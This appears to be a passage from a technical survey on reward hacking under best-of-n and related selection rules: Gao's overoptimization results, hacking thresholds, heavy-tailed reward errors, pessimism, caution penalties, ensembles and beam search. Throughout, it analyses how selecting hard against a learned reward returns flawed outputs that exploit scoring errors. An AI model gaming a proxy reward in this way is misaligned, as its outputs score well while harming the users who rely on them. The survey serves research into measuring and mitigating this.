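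Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, because with such noise the true reward would still rise with the score. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping.

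Behaviour on individual prompts is erratic, which the averages don't show. In one example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the small reward model picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the gold reward is evidently fallible too.

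Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each, they found the peak gold reward over budgets of up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. The peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. (Growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%.)

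Their theory offers an explanation for this slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only some fraction p of these is relevant to a given prompt. The data can therefore support choosing the best of at most about 2pM responses. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of that many exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The theory also implies that the divergence worth allowing should grow with log(pM), so a reward trained on more comparisons justifies a larger n, though the exact value still has to be measured.

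### Finding the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues ask when a decline like this must occur. They consider the average true reward at each percentile u of the learned reward. The expected true reward of best-of-n is a weighted average of these values, with weights nuⁿ⁻¹ that shift towards the highest percentiles as n grows. They describe four possible outcomes.

| True reward from low to high scores | Effect of increasing n | Name |
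|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | True reward keeps rising | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | True reward peaks, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | True reward dips, then recovers | Reward grokking |
| Falls throughout | True reward falls at once | Immediate decline |

Since n starts at 1, the point where true reward changes direction may not be visible if it comes early. For instance, if true reward starts falling at low scores, drawing more candidates may lower it from the start. In the reward hacking case, the hacking threshold is the number of candidates at which true reward peaks.

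In one illustration that can be solved exactly, true reward at percentile u of the learned reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward under best-of-n is proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)]. It is 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 at n = 12 and 13, and falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

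Some bounded true rewards fit none of the four shapes, although Khalaf and colleagues state that the shapes cover all of them. For example, a true reward could be 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, its average peaks at 0.61 when n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs to 0.95 near n = 4,650 before falling again. Their proof relies on a theorem about a fixed function, but the function they apply it to changes with n. The four shapes do hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases.

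This matters for HedgeTune, their procedure for finding the threshold. It needs a sample of outputs with both a learned score and a true reward, which in practice might come from a larger reward model or a language model judge. It converts the learned scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops changing:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. A standard root-finding method gives a value that the procedure rounds to a whole number. If the curve has several turns, the method may stop at the wrong one.

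Computing the whole curve of true reward against n from the same data is safer and takes little more computation. If the m outputs for a prompt are sorted by learned score and the i-th lowest is given a weight of (i/m)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/m)ⁿ, the weighted average of their true rewards estimates the result of best-of-n for any n, without generating more outputs. The sample must be much larger than the values of n being considered, because a fault that occurs in one output in a thousand will be absent from 37% of samples of 1,000.

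Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of candidates. The number is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, plus one so that there is always a candidate. The average number of candidates, μ + 1, can take any value from 1 upwards, so it can be adjusted more finely than a whole number. For the same average score percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds the minimum possible by at most 0.007 nats. This result concerns the learned score, so Best-of-Poisson needs tuning against true reward as much as best-of-n does.

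In the main test, reward models with 44 million parameters were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and in some runs 25% of the labels were wrong. The test data had 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. True reward declined more with noisy labels and with less training data. When true reward rose and then fell, stopping at the threshold kept the gain for both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. In some runs true reward fell from the start, so the best budget was a single candidate. In others it was flat or falling at small and medium budgets and rose at large ones, which someone testing only small budgets would miss.

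A threshold chosen on average treats all prompts alike, but some methods choose n separately for each prompt, usually by stopping when another draw is unlikely to improve the score enough. If the best candidate so far is at percentile u, one more draw improves the percentile by (1 − u)²/2 on average, which at the 90th percentile is half a percentage point. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch and then decide whether to draw a second, based on the best score so far and how long the first batch took. In simulations their method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with a lower combined penalty for generations and waiting time. But it maximises the learned score minus that penalty, so it saves computation without protecting against reward hacking, and it may keep drawing on a prompt until a flawed answer appears.

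### Heavy-tailed errors

Rare but very large errors in the learned reward can make selection fail even when they are unrelated to quality. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Normal errors are light-tailed, and when they are independent of quality and have the same variance, the selected candidate's true quality keeps improving with the number of candidates, n. On average, it is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean at n = 16 and 2.29 at n = 1,000.

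Suppose instead that the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, and that quality is still normal. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error is typically around 100 points, while the best candidate's quality is less than four points above average. The candidate with the largest error is therefore almost always selected, and because errors are independent of quality, its expected quality is only average. As n grows, the expected quality of the selected candidate rises at first and then falls back to the generator's average. It falls below that average only if large errors also tend to occur on bad outputs.

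Developers who train against a learned reward often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model close to where it started. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this may not help when errors are heavy-tailed, because some models can reach an arbitrarily high reward with no gain in true quality. With the error distribution above, outputs with errors over a million points have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1,000 points to the average score but increases the divergence by only 0.02 nats. With normal errors, such outputs are so improbable that the same change would require an enormous divergence.

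Best-of-n is less prone to amplifying very rare outputs, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. It would need about a billion candidates to return a one-in-a-trillion output once in a thousand requests. Two systems with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how much they amplify the rarest outputs, so KL divergence alone does not show how vulnerable a system is.

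*Catastrophic Goodhart* also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models with an optimisation method, and found results consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are therefore not the obvious explanation for declines in practice. The invented quotations produced a decline without any extreme scores, because the error and the lower quality occurred in the same outputs. Still, the tails of one reward model are weak evidence about those of another, or of rewards that are not learned from preferences.

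### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

For a single prompt, best-of-n can remove most of the distinct texts. If the generator has very many equally likely texts, best-of-n divides their effective number by the exponential of the KL divergence, a factor of about 6.3 at n = 16 and 368 at n = 1,000. This may be harmless, since a generator with billions of possible texts still has millions left, and those may cover all the same kinds of text.

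Drawing more candidates reduces the effective number of kinds only if their scores differ. Take two kinds of story that are equally common and equally good, with normally distributed scores that average half a standard deviation higher for one kind. That kind makes up about 71% of the winners at n = 16, 78% at n = 100 and 84% at n = 1,000. The effective number of kinds falls from 2 to about 1.55, a much smaller drop than when invented quotations took over. If a kind is slightly overrated on average, its share of the winners grows slowly with n, but a kind that gets the very highest scores makes up nearly all the winners once n is well above one divided by its frequency.

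Variety across prompts depends on whether the reward favours the same feature everywhere. If it favours a different city for each travel question, each question gets a narrower range of answers, but answers can still vary from one question to the next. If it favours bullet points for every question, answers to unrelated questions start to look alike. A user who asks each question once will notice the repeated bullet points, but not the narrower range of cities for each question.

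Gao, Aouad, Khalaf and their colleagues measured reward but not variety. Verma and colleagues measured variety only through the word counts at n = 2 already described. One of their watermarks removes variety entirely by replacing the random choice of words with a fixed procedure, so the model always gives the same text for the same prompt. Every candidate is then identical, and selection gains nothing at any n. Verma and colleagues had to put some randomness back before best-of-n could work.

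Word counts are weak evidence of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that in creative writing, more than half of the distinct stories on each prompt disappeared, but the length-corrected n-gram score fell only from 1.16 for the base model to 1.02 for the final version of one line of Olmo 3 models.

Their n-gram scores show that further training can narrow the answers to a single prompt, at least in wording. On summaries of XSum news articles, the score was 0.99 after the model learned to imitate example answers, 0.77 after preference training and 0.72 for the final version. On creative writing, the score was 1.02 both after imitation and for the final version.

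In theory, fine-tuning and best-of-n can narrow outputs to a similar degree. A model that perfectly maximised a learned reward minus a KL penalty would multiply each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When the reward is the score percentile, Best-of-Poisson produces nearly the same distribution. Actual training may not reach this optimum. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using it to compare the two methods. Best-of-n also leaves the generator unchanged, so reducing n restores the lost variety.

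Another way to use a budget is to make the candidates more varied. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini differently worded instructions for the same programming problems. With 100 attempts per problem, varying the problem-solving advice in the prompt raised the share solved from 82% to 90%, while inserting grammatical nonsense left it at 82%. In further tests, ideas relevant to the task helped most, and unrelated ones, such as suggestions for baking recipes, did not help.

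Those programs had to pass hidden tests, so an unusual candidate could only help, but with a learned reward it can also do harm. For example, if varying the prompt raised the frequency of invented quotations from 1% to 2%, the chance of returning one at n = 16 would rise from 15% to 28%.

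## Choosing a selection rule that relies less on the top score

Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring candidate, which is also the one whose score is most likely to be too high. Drawing fewer candidates reduces this problem but gives up some good ones. Other rules keep n large and change how the output is chosen. Whether such a rule stops true reward from falling as n grows is a separate question from whether it keeps the returned outputs varied.

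To compare the rules, suppose a generator suggests ten recipes for a dinner party. The learned reward gives the highest score to a chicken recipe that reads well but leaves the meat undercooked.

| Dish | Candidates | Score | Unfamiliarity | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Curry | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Paella | 1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Undercooked chicken | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

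Best-of-n returns the chicken. Only one of the rules below uses the unfamiliarity column. If the generator also always produces the four dishes in these proportions, each rule's shares approach the ones calculated below as n grows.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with odds that favour high scores. It returns candidate i with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ),

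where rᵢ is the candidate's score and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero the rule becomes best-of-n, and a very large λ makes it a random draw. (Some papers use the inverse of λ, so that larger values mean stricter selection.) At λ = 1, the rule returns the chicken 37% of the time, lasagne and curry 25% each, and paella 14%.

With λ fixed, the distribution of returned outputs converges as n grows. Each output's probability approaches its original probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. True reward therefore converges too, but possibly to a low value. Suppose 1% of answers have a flaw and the scores of the rest follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At λ = 1, flawed answers make up 25% of the returned answers if they score 4, and 95% if they score 8. The size of the scoring error matters because this rule uses the values of the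 scores, while best-of-n uses only their order.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the settled distribution and the actual one is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At n = 100, this bound is 0.014 nats for λ = 0.5 and 55 nats for λ = 0.1. The second bound is too loose to be useful, so strict selection may need far more candidates before its distribution settles.

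In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tested soft best-of-n with Olmo-2 1B, a small language model, on prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. They selected answers with either a strong or a weak reward model and used a language model judge as the true reward. With the weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. Their theory supports this result, but it compares upper limits on how far each rule can fall short, and the rule with the lower limit may not perform better. With a perfect reward, their analysis favours best-of-n.

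To set the temperature, Khalaf and colleagues hold n fixed and use HedgeTune to choose λ. If n is so small that even best-of-n does not reach the hacking threshold, softening the selection cannot help.

### Pessimism about rarely produced outputs

A learned reward has usually been trained on few examples of outputs that the generator seldom produces. Pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning, means assuming the worst where there is little evidence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle by penalising the chi-squared divergence from the generator. If p(y) is the generator's probability for an output y and q(y) is its probability after selection, this divergence is half the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over the generator's outputs.

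Squaring the ratio greatly increases the penalty for making a rare output common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, raising an event's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand added only 0.02 nats of KL divergence, but it adds about 500,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

The rule has two steps. It first draws n candidates and gives each a weight

w(y) = max{0, (r(y) − c)/β},

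where β sets the strength of the penalty and c is a cut-off chosen to make the average weight 1. It then goes through candidates one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The weight depends on the score alone, so two candidates with equal scores get equal weights even if one is much rarer. The protection comes from the weight growing in a straight line with the score. Under soft best-of-n it grows exponentially.

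In the dinner example, β = 1 gives a cut-off of 0.45. The chicken then has a weight of 2.55 and each lasagne has a weight of 0.55, so the rule returns the chicken about a quarter of the time. At β = 0.1, the cut-off rises to 2 and the rule returns only the chicken, so a penalty that is too weak gives no protection.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β and enough candidates, true reward cannot drop below a certain level however large n becomes, though it can still fall towards that level.

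They tested the rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). Each question has a known answer, so the true reward was exact. Their main comparison used Phi-3-Mini as the generator, four learned rewards and a budget of 8,192 candidates. With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. Pessimism had a higher average than best-of-n in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward, but most of the differences were also within the margins of error. With one of the better reward models, best-of-n was slightly ahead on all three tasks.

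That comparison used the best β for pessimism but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates, so it provides little evidence about best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, interpret the same experiments as mostly favouring best-of-n once n is tuned.

### Is best-of-n optimal?

The two papers' theoretical results also seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can be suboptimal even with the best possible n, while Sriraman and Block prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

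Huang and colleagues treat true reward as a number and judge the learned reward by its mean squared error, ε², on the generator's outputs. They compare the average true reward of the returned output with the average for some better model. The shortfall depends on coverage, C, the average of q*(y)/p(y) over the better model's outputs, where q*(y) is the better model's probability of giving output y and p(y) is the generator's. C is large if the better model often gives answers that the generator rarely gives.

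No rule that only draws and scores candidates can guarantee a shortfall much below √(Cε²). For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper limit on the shortfall is

C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the C/n term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates, while the ε√n term grows because selection finds more of the reward's errors. The n that best balances the two gives a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). With C near 1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is about 0.01, ten times the 0.001 that the general limit allows. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n does this badly at every n, while pessimism with the right β matches the general limit.

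An important exception is that tuned best-of-n also matches the limit when the better model makes no output many times more likely than the generator does. This condition holds for tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues suspect it is why their experiments showed such small differences.

Sriraman and Block replace average true reward with win rate, the chance that the returned output beats a random draw from the generator, counting ties as half. They measure the learned reward's error, ε_pw, by how often it disagrees with the true reward about random pairs. For coverage they use

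E_M = Σ max{0, q*(y) − M p(y)},

which is the part of the better model's probability that exceeds M times the generator's. Best-of-n then falls short by at most about nε_pw + E_n, again leaving out constants and logarithms. No rule can guarantee less than about the smallest value of Mε_pw + E_M over all M, so with the right n, best-of-n does about as well as any rule can. The nε_pw part still grows with n, so reward hacking remains possible.

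The two results are compatible, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a reward of 100 and the rest have rewards between 0 and 1. An answer at the 99th percentile beats 99% of random draws, and the rare answer beats nearly all of them. Choosing the 99th-percentile answer instead of the rare one therefore lowers the win rate by about one percentage point but lowers the reward by at least 99 points.

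A learned reward can also do well on one measure of error and badly on the other. Doubling every score can make the squared error large without changing any comparison. When answers are almost equally good, tiny errors can change their order, which produces many wrong comparisons but hardly any squared error.

Sriraman and Block suggest that the earlier result is an artefact of its assumptions. That seems too strong when it matters how bad a failure is, because win rate counts a dangerous answer and a dull one as the same loss. For choosing among acceptable chat replies, win rate is closer to how developers collect preferences and judge models. Both analyses concern worst cases and leave out constants, so developers can't use either one to choose n.

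Their paper also proposes a simpler form of pessimism, which draws n candidates, keeps the top ⌈n/M⌉ by score, and returns one of these at random. If a flaw occurs in a fraction p of the model's outputs, the returned output has it with probability at most Mp, however large n is. With M = 8.5 and many candidates, the returned output's average percentile is 94%, the same as for best-of-16. In the earlier example of invented quotations, this rule would return an output containing one at most 8.5% of the time, compared with 15% for best-of-16.

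Sriraman and Block prove that the rule's guarantee does not get worse as n grows, and that the chi-squared rule can do far worse when measured by win rate. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where steady behaviour at large n isn't needed. In the dinner example, M = 2 keeps the chicken, the paella and the three curries, so the rule still returns the chicken 20% of the time.

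### Caution

Unlike the rules so far, the one proposed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the scores of individual candidates that look unfamiliar. The paper argues that limiting the whole distribution is too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike, including better ones.

The method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that a predictor gets wrong. Yu and colleagues took the internal representation of each answer from a middle layer of the reward model, T(y). They trained a small network, P, to predict it on ordinary outputs from the generator. A large prediction error on a new candidate suggests that it is unlike those outputs. The selected candidate is the one with the highest value of

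r(y) − λ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. In the dinner example, the unfamiliarity column stands for the squared error. At λ = 1 the adjusted scores are 0.8 for lasagne, 1.0 for curry, 0.7 for paella and 0.5 for the chicken, so curry wins. Below λ = 0.75 the chicken wins, and above 1.67 lasagne does. No value of λ returns the paella, which is the best dish.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, mainly with the learned reward OASST, and up to n = 512 candidates. True reward was again exact. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K answers, so the other two tests, harder mathematics and a mixed set of reasoning problems, differed from its training data. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

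| Test | Best-of-n | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard but did not eliminate it. On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward. The reward worked so badly there that the most familiar-looking answer was right more often than the one with the highest reward. Much of caution's benefit can therefore come from choosing typical answers.

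How well the penalty works depends on what the predictor is trained to predict and how large it is. When the small network predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Full-sized predictors had about half the prediction error of lightweight ones, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2% compared with 81.3 to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong predictor also reconstructs unusual answers well, so they no longer stand out.

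### Best-of-Majority

For questions with short answers, frequency is a simpler sign of typicality. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, combine it with the learned reward as follows:

1. Draw n responses and group those with equivalent answers.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the responses is below a threshold α.
3. Return the k remaining answers with the highest scores, or all of them if fewer than k remain.

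Frequency helps because a reward with a small average error cannot be very wrong about common answers. If an answer has probability at least α and the reward's mean squared error is ε², the error on that answer is at most ε/√α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 1%, the error on any surviving answer is at most 0.1.

Di and colleagues prove that with enough candidates and a threshold of three quarters of the best answer's probability, the shortfall is as small as any rule can guarantee, up to a constant factor. That probability isn't known in advance, and if the threshold is too high, the rule discards the best answer before it is scored.

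In the dinner example, α = 0.2 removes the paella and the chicken. The rule then returns curry for k = 1, and curry and lasagne for k = 2. But ten draws are too few to estimate frequencies reliably. In 26% of new sets of ten, the chicken would appear at least twice and be kept. With 1,000 draws, it would almost never make up 20% of the set.

The experiments used two generators, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a 7-billion-parameter learned reward for mathematics. True reward was whether any of the k returned answers was correct. With Qwen3-4B, Best-of-Majority beat both best-of-n and majority voting on MATH-500 at every k tested, from 1 to 10. On GSM8K and AIME24, a set of competition problems, it beat best-of-n only at small k.

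Di and colleagues also varied n from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24. Best-of-n tended to get worse as n grew, while Best-of-Majority showed no significant decline and beat both alternatives from n = 200 upward. The threshold in most of these tests was only 0.5%, or ten copies of an answer among 2,000 samples, so the rule removed very rare answers but kept many uncommon ones.

Long texts are harder to handle because two stories are almost never identical. Someone has to decide which stories count as the same kind, so the problems of measuring variety also affect the selection rule.

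### Ensembles of reward models

A selection rule can also combine scores from several reward models, so that one model's error has less effect on the choice. It can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose a second reward model gives lasagne 1.0, curry 1.4, paella 1.8 and the chicken 1.2. The chicken still has the highest average, at 2.1 against 1.9 for the paella, but the paella wins if the rule uses the lower of each dish's two scores.

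This works only if the second model does not share the first one's mistake. If K members have equal error variance e², and a fraction ρ of it is common to all of them, the variance of the average score's error is

e²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

In the earlier example, where errors varied as much as true quality, half of a winner's scoring lead reflected true quality. Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors raises that share to 83%. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five raises it to only 63%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%.

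In 2023 Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that using an ensemble of reward models reduces overoptimization. Later that year Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

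Later work has looked for cheaper signs of uncertainty. Caution needs one reward model and a small predictor, though Yu and colleagues compared it in their main experiments with best-of-n and the random-network version, not with an ensemble. The theory has lagged behind. Of the practical attempts to build uncertainty into best-of-n, Sriraman and Block write that none has a guarantee substantially better than that of best-of-n itself. (Alternating between rewards during retraining raises separate issues, which "Training the next model on selected outputs" covers.)

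### When safer selection narrows the outputs

The main results in all these papers are accuracies, judge ratings or theoretical guarantees, not measures of variety. The dinner example shows why such results and variety can move in opposite directions. The table gives the results each rule approaches as n grows.

| Rule | Average true quality | Effective number of dishes |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1.15 | 3.2 |
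| Best-of-n | 0 | 1.0 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| Chi-squared pessimism, β = 1 | 1.06 | 3.9 |
| Random choice from the top half | 1.30 | 2.6 |
| Caution, λ = 1 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.2, k = 1 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| Lower of two rewards | 2.00 | 1.0 |

Soft best-of-n and chi-squared pessimism give more variety than the generator, but partly because they return the undercooked chicken more often. On average, their outputs are worse than a random draw. The rules that avoid the chicken all return a single dish.

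At smaller n, caution can leave less variety than ordinary best-of-n. With fresh sets of ten candidates, best-of-n returns the chicken 65% of the time, paella 24% and curry 11%, for an effective number of 2.4 and an average quality of 0.64. Caution at λ = 1 returns curry 97% of the time, which raises average quality to 1.49 but lowers the effective number to 1.1. The penalty removes both the good and the bad rare dish because both look unfamiliar.

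The same preference can reduce variety across prompts. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the learned reward ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct solution in the required format rose from 976th to first. Favouring a familiar format does no harm when the format is part of the task, but on a creative request the same penalty would favour the generator's most common style, regardless of subject.

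Best-of-Majority can return several different answers when k is more than one, but all of them must be common. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models does not penalise rarity directly, but it may do so indirectly if the models disagree more about unusual outputs than ordinary ones.

Using unfamiliarity only to screen candidates might lose less diversity. In the dinner example, discarding everything with an unfamiliarity above 2 removes the chicken but keeps the paella, and choosing at random among the remaining high scorers would then keep some variety. But this works only because the good rare dish happens to have a lower unfamiliarity than the bad one, and a developer would have to check on labelled outputs that the same pattern holds before relying on this method.

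## Selecting among unfinished outputs

Best-of-n and the other rules described so far are applied only after every candidate is finished. Selecting among partial answers helps most when answers are long and good finished candidates are rare, but it depends on early scores, which are often wrong.

### Beam search and particle filtering

Beam search and particle filtering both divide an answer into steps, such as the lines of a mathematical solution. A process reward model usually scores these steps.

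Beam search keeps b partial answers at a time and considers K candidates at each step:

1. Extend each kept answer with K/b alternative next steps.
2. Score all K candidates.
3. Keep the b candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest.

The search repeats this until all b answers are finished. With b = 8 and K = 64, it drops 56 candidates at every step.

Particle filtering keeps N partial answers, called particles, and replaces the fixed cut-off with a lottery:

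1. Extend each particle with one next step from the generator.
2. Score each particle and divide its score by the total, which gives weights that add up to one.
3. Resample, which means drawing N particles with replacement according to these weights.

A particle with a high weight may be copied several times, while one with a low weight may be dropped. Copies start out identical and diverge as the generator adds different next steps.

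The effective sample size describes how evenly the weights are spread:

1 / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of particles, N, when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. With four particles and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squared weights add up to 0.52, so the effective sample size is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The effective number for the same weights is higher, at 2.6, because the effective sample size squares the weights, which reduces the influence of small ones. The effective sample size doesn't measure how different the particles are, so four copies of the same text with equal scores have an effective sample size of 4.

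The method of drawing also affects which particles survive. Four independent draws miss a particle with a weight of 0.1 about 66% of the time. Systematic resampling uses one random number to place N equally spaced pointers along the weights, so each particle gets N times its weight in copies, rounded up or down. With four pointers, the particle with a weight of 0.1 is lost 60% of the time, and the one with a weight of 0.7 always gets two or three copies.

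### How early scores remove right answers

It is usually hard to tell from the first step whether a solution will succeed, so early scores should be close together. Suppose four partial solutions score 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and only one of those scoring 0.3 would end correctly. Systematic resampling drops that one 8% of the time. If the reward model is overconfident and gives the fourth solution 0.7 and the others 0.1, resampling drops the correct one 60% of the time. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a test of ranking accuracy would not detect the overconfidence. Beam search uses only the ranking, so if it kept one solution, it would drop the correct one in both cases.

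Small leads can also build up. Suppose two approaches start with equal numbers of particles and score 0.6 and 0.5 at every step. Each round of resampling multiplies the ratio of their particle counts by 1.2 on average, so after 20 rounds the ratio is about 38 to 1. The effective sample size never falls below 99% of N, because it reflects only the current weights. Weighting particles by the change in their scores since the previous step would count the lead once instead of 20 times.

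The loss of variety is not always large, at least by word counts. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steered a text generator towards toxic language and compared particle methods with best-of-n. The share of distinct words was 0.26 for the particle methods and 0.29 for best-of-n, and the share of distinct word pairs was about 0.71 and 0.74 respectively. The generator adds a lot of randomness after each resampling, which helps copies diverge.

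### When search falls behind repeated sampling

Searching with a learned reward can work well on a small budget but do worse than generating many complete answers when the budget is larger. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* with two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, after training them on each benchmark's training problems.

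Two kinds of learned reward guided beam search. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. It was trained on 50 sampled solutions per problem for GSM8K and 100 for MATH, each labelled by its final answer. A process reward model judges whether each step is correct. It was trained on Math-Shepherd, an open collection of step labels. Those labels were noisy and incomplete, which may explain why this model did worse.

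The tests used GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. In two more tests, the generator and the learned reward were trained on four of the MATH levels and tested on the remaining one, either level 4 or level 5.

The outcome measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished path was correct. Answer keys made it possible to compute coverage exactly. Like pass@k, coverage doesn't show which method gives a user the better single answer.

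On GSM8K with the process reward model, beam search with one finished path scored more than 20 points higher than a single independent attempt. By 16 paths it scored lower than the same number of independent attempts, and at 32 it was about five points behind. On MATH with the outcome value model, independent attempts overtook beam search at four paths and were about 20 points ahead at 32.

These comparisons use equal numbers of finished paths but not equal amounts of computation. Beam search drew eight candidates for every path it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text per finished path. Its early lead is therefore partly due to extra computation, and its later deficit would be larger in a comparison at equal computation.

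The table shows beam search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the generator.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | Process model, 1 path | Process model, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
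| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the value model, the deficit at 32 paths grew steadily with difficulty and was larger when the level was missing from training. The process model's pattern was less regular, and leaving out level 5 made little difference. Part of the trend may be a ceiling effect, since two methods that both solve nearly every easy problem cannot differ much on them.

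Yu, Li and Wang examined where searches went wrong with the outcome value model, 8 places and 64 candidates. They completed each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if no candidate at some step was valid, and to selection if valid candidates existed but the search kept none of them. Between 77% and 89% of failures occurred at selection, depending on the generator and the test. The labels are approximate, because if a partial solution has a 5% chance of success, all 16 completions would fail 44% of the time.

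With the number of places fixed at eight, raising the number of candidates did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it. A separate test looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. Larger pools contained a valid partial solution for more problems, but selection by the learned reward was often no more likely to keep one. This resembles the winner's curse in best-of-n, except that in beam search it recurs at every step.

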